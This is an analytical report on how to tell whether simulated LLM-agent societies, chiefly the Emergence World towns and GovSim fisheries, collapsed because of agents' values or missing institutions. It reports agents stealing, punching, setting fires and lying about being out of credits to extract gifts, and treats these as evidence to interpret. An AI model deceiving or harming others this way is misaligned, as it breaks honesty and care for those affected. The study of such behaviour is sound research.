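# How to tell whether a simulated society collapsed because of its agents' values or because it lacked stabilizing institutions

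## What a collapse in a simulated society could mean

A simulated society is a computer model in which several artificial agents act over time in a shared world with its own rules, resources and records. In May 2026, the company Emergence AI reported on five such worlds, each with ten agents that ran on commercial AI models. The world that ran on xAI's Grok lost all its agents in about four days. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) reported in its headline that Grok "went extinct within 4 days".

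Much of the press treated the collapse as evidence of the model's character. Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* describes Grok as "known for lacking guardrails", under a line predicting total societal collapse if it ruled the world. In *EMERGENCE WORLD*, its own account of the study, Emergence AI declined to present the results as causal claims about the models. This caution was justified, because a town of agents can die out for reasons that have little to do with what the agents want. Perhaps nobody could have earned enough to live there, or the agents forgot to eat, or no one had the power to stop a thief.

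### How a run proceeds

Agent-based simulation is older than language models. A researcher writes rules for the individuals and their world, but doesn't code the group's outcome, then runs the program to see what the group does. In Sugarscape, the best-known example, simple agents wander a grid and gather food. Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published it in 1996. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a version in which the agents are language models. An agent uses two units of energy when it moves and one when it stays put, and it dies when its energy reaches zero.

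Sugarscape's original agents followed a few fixed lines of code. An LLM agent instead uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as the model plus a "harness" of ordinary code. The harness describes the agent's situation in text, sends it to the model, reads an action from the reply, carries it out and starts again with the result.

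In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) divide each turn of a simulation into five steps. The simulator determines what each agent can see, then selects which agents may act. Those agents choose their actions, the agents' memories and beliefs update, and the world changes in response. The language model's main role is to choose the actions. The designer decides nearly everything else, including what an agent gains or loses from each action.

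Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had five LLM agents fish a shared lake for up to twelve rounds. In each round, the agents choose their catches, then talk and may propose laws written as short computer programs. A checker tests each program on a copy of the simulated world before the agents vote. Laws that win a majority take effect and stay in force. The fish left in the lake double, up to its capacity, and the agents carry a written memory of the round into the next. Each agent needs seven fish a round and can use savings to cover a bad catch. An agent with too few fish and no savings drops out permanently.

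### Which loss counts

In this report, collapse means the loss of what a society needs to continue: its members, its shared resource or its ability to act together. A society can lose one of these without losing the others, and crime is separate from all three. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind the headlines, counts deaths, crimes and votes separately, and the counts do not rise and fall together. The world that ran on Google's Gemini recorded 683 crimes, but all ten agents survived. The one that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini recorded two crimes, and all its agents died within seven days. OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated incident-monitor entry that does not represent the organisation's official view, lists Gemini among the models that "maintained order", although its agents survived amid hundreds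 of crimes.

Desmarais explains in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* that agents in these towns could die by running out of energy or because a council voted to remove them. The same death count might therefore reflect a famine or a political decision.

Other studies measure collapse by the state of the resource, not of the agents who use it. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, the fishery that Rehm later adapted. Their lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and they declare a collapse when the stock falls below 5 tons.

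Political deadlock is harder to see because it can set in while everyone is still alive and the lake is half full. In Rehm's runs, the agents often drafted laws that would have reduced the number of members to feed, then voted them down. Laws whose preview named the member they would expel passed 1.6% of the time. Rehm's main measure counts a community as "intact" if it lasts all twelve rounds and nobody starves, even if it has expelled some of its members.

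### Five candidate causes

A collapse could mean that the society was in *an impossible world*. In the harshest of Rehm's three lakes, the capacity shrinks to 56 fish, so the group can take at most 28 a round without running the stock down, but five agents need 35. Rehm designed the lake so that fishing alone can't feed all five, however kind or farsighted they are.

Another is *missing stabilizers*. An institution is a rule or body that determines who may do what, what the consequences are, and how disputes or exchanges are settled. A stabilizer is an institution or other feature that pushes a disturbed society back towards working order. On Rehm's most generous lake, which could yield 50 fish a round where 35 were needed, societies stayed intact in 21 of 40 runs when agents couldn't make laws and in 30 of 40 when they could. This gain is only suggestive, because it is no longer statistically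 significant once Rehm corrects for having run six such comparisons. Institutions also don't always act as stabilizers. On the harshest lake, the same power to make laws raised the number of intact runs only from zero to one.

A collapse may also result from *instructions that invite harm*. Piatti and colleagues let four agents settle into sustainable fishing for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and not care about the others' welfare. The share of runs in which the resource lasted the full twelve months fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. The newcomer's greed came from the prompt, so it would be odd to blame the model for it.

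*Poor planning* can make a society collapse even when its agents want it to prosper. The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules but, according to Emergence AI, failed to take the actions that would have kept them alive. Piatti and colleagues similarly attribute most of the failures in their own study to the models not working out how a large catch would affect the lake months later.

The remaining possibility is *bad values*, meaning ends that an agent's conduct favours across many settings, not just in the one that rewards them. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a community of 25 agents who work in shared factories and must consume a ration every day. When they used prompts to remove the agents' benevolence, the population quickly collapsed, although the rules of the world had not changed. This is the closest example of a collapse caused by values alone, but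 it has two limitations. The values came from prompts, so they only stand in for the values a model acquires in training. The three factories could also produce only 25 units a day at full efficiency, about what the 25 residents consume, so there was no surplus to absorb mistakes.

Each cause calls for a different repair. Bad values call for retraining the model or choosing another, while a harmful instruction calls for editing the prompt. Poor planners may need a stronger model or more time to reason, and a lawless town may need a court. A world that cannot feed its inhabitants needs more food, a reserve or fewer inhabitants. A wrong diagnosis wastes effort and can make things worse. A developer who retrains agents after a famine that nobody could have survived will see them starve again. One who adds a court to a town of consistently cruel agents may find that they use it to harm each other.

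Li and Tao think the error usually runs in one direction. When a simulation omits or oversimplifies markets, enforcement or voting rules, they argue, researchers are liable to credit the agents' social behaviour with effects that the environment produced. Their position paper does not count how often this happens, but the mechanism is easy to reproduce by hand.

### How sensible choices empty a lake

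A common-pool resource is a shared stock, such as a fishery, that anyone may draw on and that shrinks when people overuse it. It tends to create a social dilemma, in which each member does better by taking more, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off when all take more.

In a two-month version of the GovSim lake scenario, five fishers share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. In the first month, each takes either 10 or 20 tons. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, and in the second month the fishers divide them all equally. If everyone takes 10 tons in the first month, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, and each fisher gets another 20, for a total of 30. The table shows one fisher's total over both months.

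| Other fishers who take 20 | Total after taking 10 | Total after taking 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 36 |
| 1 | 26 | 32 |
| 2 | 22 | 28 |
| 3 | 18 | 24 |
| 4 | 14 | 20 |

In every row, a fisher ends up with 6 tons more by taking 20 tons than by taking 10. Taking the extra 10 tons in the first month leaves 20 tons less in the lake in the second, but the fisher who took them bears only a fifth of that loss, or 4 tons, and the other four bear the rest. So all five take 20, the lake is empty after a month, and each ends up with 20 tons instead of a possible 30.

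Either different values or an institution would have saved the lake. If each fisher had cared about a neighbour's ton at least half as much as about one of their own, the 16 tons of harm to others would have counted as at least 8, more than the private gain of 6, and everyone would have held back without any law. (The break-even weight is 6/16, or 0.375.) Entirely selfish fishers would also have held back if a warden had reliably imposed a fine of 7 on anyone who took 20 tons. The collapse required both the selfishness and the lack of a warden, and an investigator cannot tell from a record of the collapse alone which of them to call the cause.

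Piatti and colleagues point out that even a purely selfish agent has to weigh today's catch against what the lake will yield later, and the later yield matters more in a twelve-month game than in a two-month one.

### How a court, a market, a reserve and a feedback loop steady a group

A *court* changes how much an agent gains from an action. On the two-month lake, any fine above 6 tons is enough to deter offenders if the court catches all of them, but the fine has to exceed 12 tons if it catches only half. A court also gives victims an alternative to retaliation, which matters in a world where one theft can start a feud.

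A *market* moves goods from those who have plenty to those who lack them, without anyone having to plan it. *You Only Align Once* (2026) uses a Sugarscape with 100 agents who need both sugar and spice and die if either runs out. Half of them use up sugar quickly and the other half spice. An agent with plenty of sugar who is almost out of spice can therefore trade with a neighbour in the opposite position, and both survive. But agents in this simulation can also agree to a trade and then fail to deliver, which creates a social dilemma, so a market without trust or enforcement may not stabilize the society.

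A *reserve* can delay collapse. In one variant of the harshest lake, Rehm gave the community a treasury of 100 units, which the agents could distribute only by passing a law. The lake falls short by at most 7 fish a round, or 84 over twelve rounds, so the treasury could in principle cover the whole gap. Intact runs rose from 1 in 40 to 11 in 40, and in ten of the eleven all five members were still there at the end. The other 29 communities failed although survival had become possible, so scarcity alone cannot explain their failure. The shortage on this lake is also permanent, so the treasury would run out after about fourteen rounds, but the experiment stops at twelve.

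In a corrective *feedback loop*, information about damage leads to behaviour that reduces it. If a bad winter leaves GovSim's lake with 80 tons of fish and the five fishers keep to their previously sustainable quota of 10 tons each, the stock falls from 80 to 60 to 20 tons, and they empty the lake in the third month. If their rule is instead to leave 50 tons in the water, they take 6 tons each in the first month, and the lake is full again by the next. The fishers follow their rule in both cases, but only the second rule adjusts the catch to the state of the lake. Communication can partly serve the same purpose. GovSim's agents see one another's catches each month and then discuss them, and Piatti and colleagues found that communication reduced overuse by 21%. Feedback can also make the damage worse, as when fishers see the stock falling and hurry to get their share before it is gone.

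### The order of the tests

It makes sense to start with easy checks that could settle the question early. An investigator first reads the world's rules and the agents' prompts, since a rule that rewards violence may explain the violence. The investigator then calculates whether a single planner acting for the whole group could have kept it alive, and what far-sighted but selfish agents would have done. If survival was possible, the investigator runs the same world with human players and with simple programs that act at random. If their societies also collapse, the language model's character is a less likely explanation.

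The more demanding experiments are worth running only after this. Economists have long studied the effects of institutions such as courts and reserves in simulated economies, and their models suggest which ones to try. The investigator adds these to the AI society one at a time without changing the agents, then restores the original world and changes the agents. The last experiment varies both together, because either change may be enough to prevent collapse on a lake like the one above, and only the combinations show how much the effect of one depends on the other. It makes sense to ask who should have supplied a missing court only after someone has shown that a court would have helped.

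## Read the world's rules and prompts before judging the agents

A simulated town's rules and prompts determine how an agent stays alive, what it gains by robbing a neighbour and what happens to it afterwards. If the designers have published them, anyone can read them without running the simulation again. Seven questions cover most of what bears on a collapse:

1. How do agents earn what they need to live, and who decides whether they get it?
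2. What kills an agent or removes it from the world?
3. What does an agent gain from a harmful act?
4. Who detects harm, and who punishes it?
5. What can the agents store for bad times?
6. How do the rules change, and who puts a change into effect?
7. What do the prompts ask the agents to do?

Researchers using older agent-based models didn't need to ask about prompts, because the agents didn't process text. Language model agents do, so a sentence about an agent's profession may affect its behavior as much as a rule about food.

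Emergence World, the study in which the Grok population died out, is a good case to practise on because Akkil and colleagues published the prompts, many of the tool descriptions and the founding constitution along with the results.

### Five towns and their results

All five towns had the same ten roles, the same map of more than 40 locations and the same starting resources. Agents in every town had the same 120 or so tools, which are actions they can request, such as walking, voting or punching. Four towns ran on one model each: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. In the fifth, Emergence AI divided the ten agents among all four models. The company planned for each run to last 15 days and meant to vary only the model.

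The paper defines a crime as a successful punch, theft or act of arson. The crime totals below come from Akkil and colleagues' post on the company's website, the proposal counts from Gizmodo, and the other figures from the paper.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 58 | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 26 | 12 |
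| Grok | 0 | 183 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 59 | 15 |

Akkil and colleagues define collapse as the loss of more than half the starting agents before the 15 days end. Three of the five towns meet that definition, but the paper calls only Grok's a collapse. None of the agents in GPT-5-mini's town survived, yet the paper classifies that town as "dysfunction without governance", a category whose definition requires an intact population.

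Some of the crime counts also vary between sources. For Grok's town, Angelo gives 180 crimes in the headline and 183 in the text, while ThePrint's *What happens in a world run by AI?* (2026) gives 204. The mixed town's total is less certain. The company's post and the press put it at 352, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The definition of a crime may explain part of the gap. The paper's general definition leaves out intimidation, but the front page of Akkil and colleagues' repository includes it. The breakdown seems to include it too, because one entry matches a threat described elsewhere in the paper. The paper doesn't explain the remaining gap. The ranking of the towns is the same with any of these numbers, but a calculation that mixed them would be wrong.

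In the paper, 98% of the individual votes in Claude's town were in favour. Gizmodo reports this figure as the share of proposals that passed, but the two shares can differ because a proposal needs 70% to pass.

### How an agent makes a living

Every agent starts with 3 ComputeCredits, the town's currency, and with energy that constantly falls. The prompt warns in capital letters that the agent will die if its energy reaches zero. To restore energy, an agent has to go home and spend credits. The only regular source of new credits is a grant. Every few days the agents present their recent achievements at a landmark called Victory Arch and vote on who deserves the money. A pitch earns nothing unless it links to evidence, such as a blog post or a code log, and the constitution lets voters choose nobody. An agent that wins no grant can ask its neighbours for credits or steal them.

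An honest agent's income depends on what the others think of it, because no job in the town pays a wage and an agent can't grow its own food. A feud can therefore reduce an agent's income in a way it wouldn't reduce a farmer's, since the agents on the other side help decide what it earns.

The listed causes of death are lack of energy and removal by vote, not violence. A punch damages its target, according to the tool catalogue, but the paper never links that damage to a death.

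Theft is profitable because the thief takes all of the victim's credits, up to 10, and then automatically runs home to hide. Home is also the only place where an agent can turn credits into energy.

Punching can restore an agent's Influence, one of four needs that the prompt lists, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Agents can also restore Influence by getting proposals accepted, writing good blog posts or posting on the town billboard. The prompt includes punching among the ways to assert "social dominance through physical interactions", along with intimidating, kissing, flirting and hugging, though the next sentence classifies physical violence as criminal. A blog post counts only if a reviewing program approves its quality, length and illustration, whereas a punch requires only a target within reach. But a hug is just as easy, so an agent short of Influence never has to hit anyone.

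Arson has no listed reward, but it closes a building for four hours, which could help an aggressor. A fire at a rival's home would keep the rival from recharging, and a fire at the police station would stop anyone from filing a complaint there. ThePrint reports that agents in Grok's town burned the police station. Akkil and colleagues included these temptations "to create genuine moral dilemmas".

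### A police station without police

Agents in this town can easily identify a thief. The theft tool's description includes a warning that the victim and anyone nearby will know who did it, and the agents keep lasting records of whom they trust and whom they are in conflict with.

The punch tool's description specifies no punishment for assault, only that it "may result in consequences". Agents can file complaints at the police station, but the tool catalogue lists no effect beyond creating the complaint. Emergence AI also ran four background agents to administer each town: a town hall administrator, a news reporter, a blog reviewer and a code reviewer. None of them hears complaints, weighs evidence or imposes fines. The repository's front page mentions the police station but doesn't describe any officers. It also lists "Self-Governance Without Enforcement" as one of the project's research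 questions, so the designers probably left out enforcement deliberately.

The agents tried to use the procedure anyway. In Gemini's town, one agent truthfully complained that Anvil had stolen credits and committed arson, and another filed a complaint claiming that Spark had stolen nothing, which the action log contradicts. A judge with access to the log could have settled both cases quickly, but without one, a false complaint counted as much as a true one.

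The town hall was the nearest thing to a court, where agents could vote to sanction or remove one another. The constitution requires 70% of all agents to support a proposal, which means seven of the ten in a full town, including the proposer. Five agents in Grok's town had broken the rules by the end of the first day. Even if the other five had all wanted to punish them, they would have needed the votes of two offenders.

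The mixed town did remove an agent called Mira. ThePrint reports that worried agents drafted an "agent removal act", under which 70% of the town voted to delete Mira. According to the company's post, Mira itself cast the decisive vote. At least one of the town's seven deaths therefore resulted from a political decision rather than famine.

*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), which simulates 18 agents in clans, lists the absence of explicit sanctions and conflict-resolution institutions among its limitations, and leaves open whether adding them would fundamentally change the agents' behavior. Akkil and colleagues list the small number of published runs, the fixed population, the choice of models and the imperfect measures, but not the absence of a court, which directly affects how to interpret a crime count.

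The town starts with no public reserve either. Each agent holds its own credits, and a successful proposal can allocate shared resources, but the published rules set nothing aside for an agent that runs short. Emergence AI also forbids resource hoarding, without stating how many credits an agent may save before it counts as hoarding. That left gifts from other agents, which averaged 0.81 credits per agent per day in Claude's town, 1.40 in Gemini's and 4.44 in the mixed town. The mixed town gave the most of the three and still lost seven of its ten members, though it may have given more only because its agents were in greater need.

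Once a proposal passes, the town hall administrator can amend the constitution, register a new tool, create or remove an agent, or alter "critical simulation parameters". The agents could in principle have voted for a judge, a relief fund or a slower loss of energy, which weakens any claim that the world's design alone caused the collapse. But approved proposals did not always take effect. The mixed town approved a proposal to create a new member called Lux, and the administrator marked it as implemented. The survivors then drew up a welcome protocol and published a letter to Lux, but Lux never appeared.

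### What the prompts ask for

Every agent is told that its ultimate goal is to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment". Agents also read a warning, headed "BIAS TOWARD ACTION", that empty talk and passive observation make energy and influence fall faster. Neither passage calls for crime, but some of the roles nearly do.

Anchor is the town's "conflict mediator", but its role description begins "You manufacture productive conflict" and calls complacency the enemy. It recommends methods including public challenges and physical confrontations. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, is told to take what it can and trade, expose or weaponise information. Flora, the resource strategist, is told to track which agents are stagnating, push for taxes and penalties, and use its resources to build loyalty or "destabilize rivals".

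These three agents started the violence in Grok's town. In the log excerpt that Akkil and colleagues print, Blackbox punches Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor hits back with the words "punch the complacency out!" About an hour later, Flora threatens Anchor over stagnant pitches and tax evasion, then steals its credits. The agents' lines match their role descriptions so closely that the agents seem to be playing parts the designers gave them.

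The prohibitions were weaker than the coverage suggested. ThePrint reports that the company was most struck that agents had clear rules against crime and broke all of them. According to the paper, agents met these rules in the constitution, the system prompt and the tool descriptions. But the constitution's five founding articles, which the paper reprints in full, cover amendments, voting, contribution, identity and the currency, and never mention theft, violence or arson. The prompt forbids violence in a short sentence after its advice on Influence. It explains how to steal credits, names the tool for doing so, and adds that theft is illegal, "not recommended" and liable to damage relationships "if you get caught". The ban on arson appears only in the arson tool's description, which advises an agent to use the tool only if its character is "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

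A reader could fairly conclude that the designers encouraged some of the trouble. But Claude's agents were given the same prompts, including the instruction to manufacture conflict, and never attacked anyone. The prompts can explain why crime was an option, but they can't by themselves explain which agents chose it.

The texts also weren't quite identical. One line of the prompt names the language model that runs the agent, so a Grok agent knew that it was Grok. Only an experiment that varies the agents' prompts can show whether such cues lead a model to act out its reputation.

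### What identical towns can show

Akkil and colleagues write, in defining their crime measure, that a high count under identical rules shows a propensity for coercion "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions". But in their limitations section they decline to make causal claims about the models, as the company does in its post. The limitations section is hard to reconcile with the definition, and its more modest position is right.

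Suppose *C*(model, town) stands for the number of crimes that ten agents on a given model commit in a given town. Emergence AI measured:

*C*(Grok, this town) = 183

*C*(Claude, this town) = 0

The town is the same in both lines, so apart from chance, the difference of 183 must come from the model. Measuring how much of Grok's 183 depends on the town would require *C*(Grok, another town), but the study tested no other town. In a town with a judge and a basic wage, Grok's agents might commit 6 crimes and Claude's none. The model would still account for the whole difference between the two populations, but changing the town would have prevented 177 of Grok's 183 crimes. If Grok's agents instead committed 180 crimes there, the change would have prevented only 3. The company's measurements are compatible with both hypothetical results.

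This is why holding the world constant can explain a difference between models but not the level of harm. According to the repository, a second season will use newer models, including a reasoning version of Grok. As described, it will add more comparisons between models in the same kind of town, but it still won't explain the level of harm.

The differences between models also need careful interpretation. The company ran each configuration several times and found the same broad pattern each time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But it published only one run per town and did not report how many runs it did or how much they varied. The ten agents in a town are not independent observations, because they react to one another. In Grok's town, a punch led to a threat and then to a theft, in chains of retaliation that lasted the whole run. Such chains could turn a small difference in aggressiveness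 between two models into a very large difference in crime.

The models were also budget versions, chosen because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive. Grok's was a "non-reasoning" variant, which answers without first working through the problem at length. That is a handicap in a town where agents must plan to stay alive, and it would be a mistake to attribute its effects to Grok's character.

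Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, published in September 2026, reports another explanation from the company's researchers, that the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to evolve distinct personality traits. The published logs don't fit this very well, because on the first day Grok's agents were already fighting and Claude's agents were already legislating.

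### The same models among different neighbours

The mixed town offers the best evidence that the models' conduct was not fixed. In the town where all ten agents ran on Grok, 4.6% of their actions broke the rules. In the mixed town, which had the same founding rules, 0.4% of the Grok agents' actions did (10 of 2,277).

One possible reason is that the agents had different neighbors. Akkil and colleagues credit a low-violation majority with restraining the others, although elsewhere in the paper they describe the same town as having a high-violation majority. Their figures for individual agents support the first description. Flora and Mira, who both ran on Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the breakdown. Six other agents committed the remaining 21, and two committed none.

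But the roles Grok played also changed. Only three agents in the mixed town ran on Grok: Blackbox, the agent scientist and the capability architect. Anchor and Flora, two of the three agents who had started the trouble in the all-Grok town, ran on Gemini. A fair test would compare the same three roles in both towns, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. Some of the fall from 4.6% to 0.4% may therefore come from the change in roles.

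Akkil and colleagues argue that violations depend on the model rather than the role. In their example, Kade, the risk researcher, broke the rules in 3.6% of actions on Grok in the all-Grok town and 0.07% on Claude in the mixed town. But that comparison changes both the model and the neighbours. A cleaner comparison in the same paper does point to the model, since Kade on Claude committed no violations in the all-Claude town.

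Yet the model can't be everything, because three agents on the same model in the same town behaved very differently. Flora broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions, Mira in 3.1% and Anchor in 0.6%. The agent with the prompt about manufacturing conflict was the most peaceful of the three, so the role description doesn't settle the matter either. Personal history may have played a part. Flora and Mira had declared themselves romantic partners and, as ThePrint tells it, set fire to the town hall, a pier and an office tower after losing faith in the town's government. (The number of Flora's fires is uncertain. The breakdown gives 28 and an appendix gives 56, exactly twice as many.)

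Claude's agents moved slightly in the other direction. Akkil and colleagues write in the company's post that Claude agents adopted coercive tactics alongside other models' agents, and suggest that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. The paper calls this "normative drift". The evidence is three acts by one Claude agent, Kade. By the tenth day, Flora had burned Kade's home and the shared library twice each. Kade threatened Flora once and then stole Flora's credits twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent, Lovely, committed none.

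Kade may have picked up its neighbours' habits. It may equally have reacted as victims tend to when an arsonist has been at large for a week and nobody will stop it. A rerun in which complaints led to fines could help separate these explanations. If Kade still stole when it could turn to a working court, the learned-norms explanation would look stronger. Emergence AI recommends "formally verified safety architectures" as the remedy, and Gizmodo points out that the company sells them.

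### A town hall that every town had

The best evidence that the models contributed to the outcomes is what their agents did with the same institutions. Claude's agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity, a standard for testing public claims, a system of reputation scores and a market for exchanging credits. Each measure needed only six votes besides the proposer's. The other single-model towns had the same town hall, administrator and voting threshold. GPT-5-mini's agents made two proposals and never voted on either. Grok's agents made ten in their short lives but never added an article to the constitution.

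The difference between the towns is hard to explain by missing institutions alone. All the towns started without a judge, but one population began building institutions within hours while another did almost nothing. It is harder to tell whether Claude's laws kept the peace, because there were no crimes before the laws to compare with the period after them, and the peace might have held without any laws. The company's post also describes the 98% of votes in favour as a sign of rubber-stamping.

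Claude's town had 18 verified cases of deception, the most of any town. Akkil and colleagues found them by having another AI model search all the logged actions for lies, then checking its findings against the town's financial records. In a typical case, an agent announced that it had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent it one, when it still had some. The rules made this lie attractive, because an agent that runs out of energy dies and its neighbours can give it money. Other agents could check the claim, at least roughly, because each agent's prompt showed the others' credits by bracket.

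Of the 29 suspected deceptions in Claude's town, the paper sets aside 11 that belonged to declared experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how others would react. That leaves 18 cases. The count treats a lie told to five neighbours as five cases, and all 29 suspected deceptions came from about six episodes. Claude's agents also lived longer. Ten agents over 15 days make 150 agent-days, so 18 cases come to 0.12 per agent-day. Grok's town had 4 verified cases in at most about 40 agent-days, or at least 0.10 per agent-day. Agents in the two towns therefore deceived others at about the same rate, although only Grok's town had any crime.

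### What the Grok agents died of

The rules don't support the conclusion that Grok's agents killed one another, and the paper doesn't report how many of the ten ran out of energy and how many were voted out. Theft could have starved some of them, but it moves credits to the thief, who can use them to stay alive.

Crime by itself is a poor explanation for the collapse. Grok's and Gemini's towns both had around 46 crimes a day (183 in about four days and 683 in 15), yet all of Grok's agents died and none of Gemini's did. Grok's rate per living agent must have been higher, since its agents were dying during those four days, but it is hard to see how crime alone could produce such different results.

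One case in the deception audit suggests another cause, poor planning. An agent in Grok's town held about 15 credits, five times what it had started with, but kept announcing that its energy was at 0% and that it needed one more credit. It never recharged. Akkil and colleagues rightly class this as a lie about scarcity. But if the agent really was running out of energy, it also made a fatal mistake, because it had enough credits to save itself. Its death could then be the result of poor planning, even though the crime statistics make it look like the result of bad character.

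Claude's agents all survived without a single theft, which shows that ten agents could live honestly in this town for 15 days. It is harder to judge how much room for error they had, because the paper doesn't specify how fast energy falls, how much a credit restores, how large a grant is or how many days pass between grants.

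## Calculate whether the society could have survived

The figures missing from Emergence World matter because survival in such a town depends partly on how fast agents use credits and how fast they can earn them. If ten agents use more credits in a week than they can earn, some of them will die however well they behave. An investigator who knows both rates can check for this without rerunning the simulation, by calculating what would happen to imaginary agents with simple, predictable behavior.

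Two hypothetical outcomes are especially useful as benchmarks. The *planner benchmark* is the best outcome that a single decision-maker acting for the whole group could reach under the world's rules. The *selfish benchmark* is the outcome if each agent pursued only its own interest, with full foresight and a stated weight on the future. Together, they suggest where to look for the cause of a collapse.

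| Could a planner have kept the group alive? | Would far-sighted selfish agents have survived? | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| No | No need to ask | The world was impossible |
| Yes | No | An institution was missing |
| Yes | Yes | The agents' planning, values or instructions |

When only the planner succeeds, blaming a missing institution means choosing between two explanations, because kinder agents might also have survived, as they would have on the two-month lake. But a designer can't count on every member being kind. And if ordinary self-interest is enough to make a society collapse, the collapse is poor evidence that its agents were unusually bad.

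### A fishery worked by hand

Rehm's lake is simple enough to solve on paper. If it holds *S* fish and the group catches *H*, the remaining *S* − *H* double, up to the lake's capacity *C*. For the stock not to shrink, 2(*S* − *H*) must be at least *S*, so the catch can be at most *S*/2. A full lake therefore sustains the largest catch, *C*/2. The five agents need 35 fish a round.

| Capacity | Sustainable catch | Agents it can feed | Left over after feeding five |
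|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 7 | 15 |
| 70 | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| 56 | 28 | 4 | −7 |

The margin for error matters as much as whether the society could have survived. At a capacity of 100, five agents can take a few fish too many every round and the lake will still refill. At a capacity of 56, four agents can survive by taking exactly 28 fish a round. If they take 29, the stock falls from 56 to 54, 50, 42 and then 26, and in the fifth round there aren't enough fish to feed them. The stock falls faster each round because every missing fish would also have doubled. This lake would pass a planner benchmark for four agents, but taking one extra fish a round would kill some of them, and it would be harsh to blame their values for that.

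The sustainable catch can also be misleading in a short run, because Rehm's lake starts full at 100 fish and shrinks over the first few rounds. If its capacity falls as fast as his rules allow, to 85, 70 and then 56, a planner could catch 57.5, 50 and 42 fish in the first three rounds while keeping the lake full. After feeding five agents, that leaves 44.5 fish in savings. The planner would then draw 7 fish a round from savings to cover the shortfall, and run the lake down over the last three rounds, since only the first twelve rounds count. Even so, the plan requires 47.25 fish in savings, 2.75 more than the group has.

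The five agents therefore fall short by less than 1% of the 420 fish they need. A perfect planner would need an outside reserve of about 3 fish, while a group that saved nothing in the good years would need up to 84. Rehm's treasury of 100 is enough for either.

### What selfishness costs

Economists and computer scientists measure the damage from selfish behaviour with a ratio that Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case equilibria*, named the price of anarchy. It depends on the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (2024) gives the version for welfare:

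*Price of anarchy* = (highest total welfare the group could reach) ÷ (total welfare at the worst Nash equilibrium)

A price of 1 means that selfishness does not reduce the group's total. On the two-month lake, the five fishers could have had 150 tons between them but ended up with 100, so the price was 1.5.

A game in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) shows how to find both numbers. Four players each take up to 30 tokens from a shared pool. Each token is worth 2.3 − 0.025*X*, where *X* is the total they take, so the group earns 2.3*X* − 0.025*X*². The group earns the most, 52.9, when *X* = 46.

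A selfish player who already holds *x* tokens gains 2.3 − 0.025*X* by taking another, but makes each of its own tokens worth 0.025 less. It stops when the gain equals that loss. With four identical players, *X* is 4*x*, so:

2.3 − 0.025(4*x*) = 0.025*x*

*x* = 18.4 and *X* = 73.6

The group then earns only 33.9, so the price of anarchy is 52.9 ÷ 33.9, or about 1.56. These selfish players waste over a third of what they could have had, but the pool doesn't collapse, because tokens keep some value until the players take more than 92. In a world with no surplus, a ratio of 1.01 could be enough to starve somebody. The ratio measures waste, so an investigator has to check survival separately.

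*Computer Science and Game Theory*, a survey of the field, notes that the formula also assumes welfare is positive. If the worst equilibrium leaves everyone with nothing, the ratio has no finite value. Studies that count losses instead of gains usually divide the losses at the worst equilibrium by the lowest possible losses.

You can use the same arithmetic to calculate how strong the missing institution needed to be. In the token game, a fee of about 0.86 per token would lead each selfish player to take 11.5, a quarter of the ideal 46. *Closed Non-atomic Resource Allocation Games* (2020) proves more generally that, in games with very many small players, the right price on each shared resource makes the selfish equilibrium worth as much as the planner's optimum.

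The same paper also proves that players keep no more after paying the fee than they would have had without it. In the token game, the fee would raise 39.7 and leave the players 13.2 between them, compared with the 33.9 they earned in the free-for-all. They end up better off only if the institution gives the money back in shares that don't depend on how much each player took. In a town where agents can starve, a court that collected fines and never spent them could cause a famine.

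### Patience, and why a long game can end in several ways

Selfish agents that live for many rounds have to weigh future gains and losses against present ones. Economists usually express this with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A gain or loss *t* rounds ahead counts γ^*t* times as much as one now. With γ = 0.95, a loss ten rounds away counts about 60% as much as a loss now, and with γ = 0.90, only about 35%.

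If five selfish fishers share the 100-fish lake indefinitely, each can take 10 fish a round and threaten to empty the lake if anyone takes more. A cheat can take at most 60 fish, because the other four take 40, and none are left for later rounds. With a discount factor of γ, keeping to 10 is worth 10 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10/(1 − γ). This is at least 60 when γ is 5/6 (about 0.83) or more, so fishers who are patient enough can conserve the lake out of self-interest alone.

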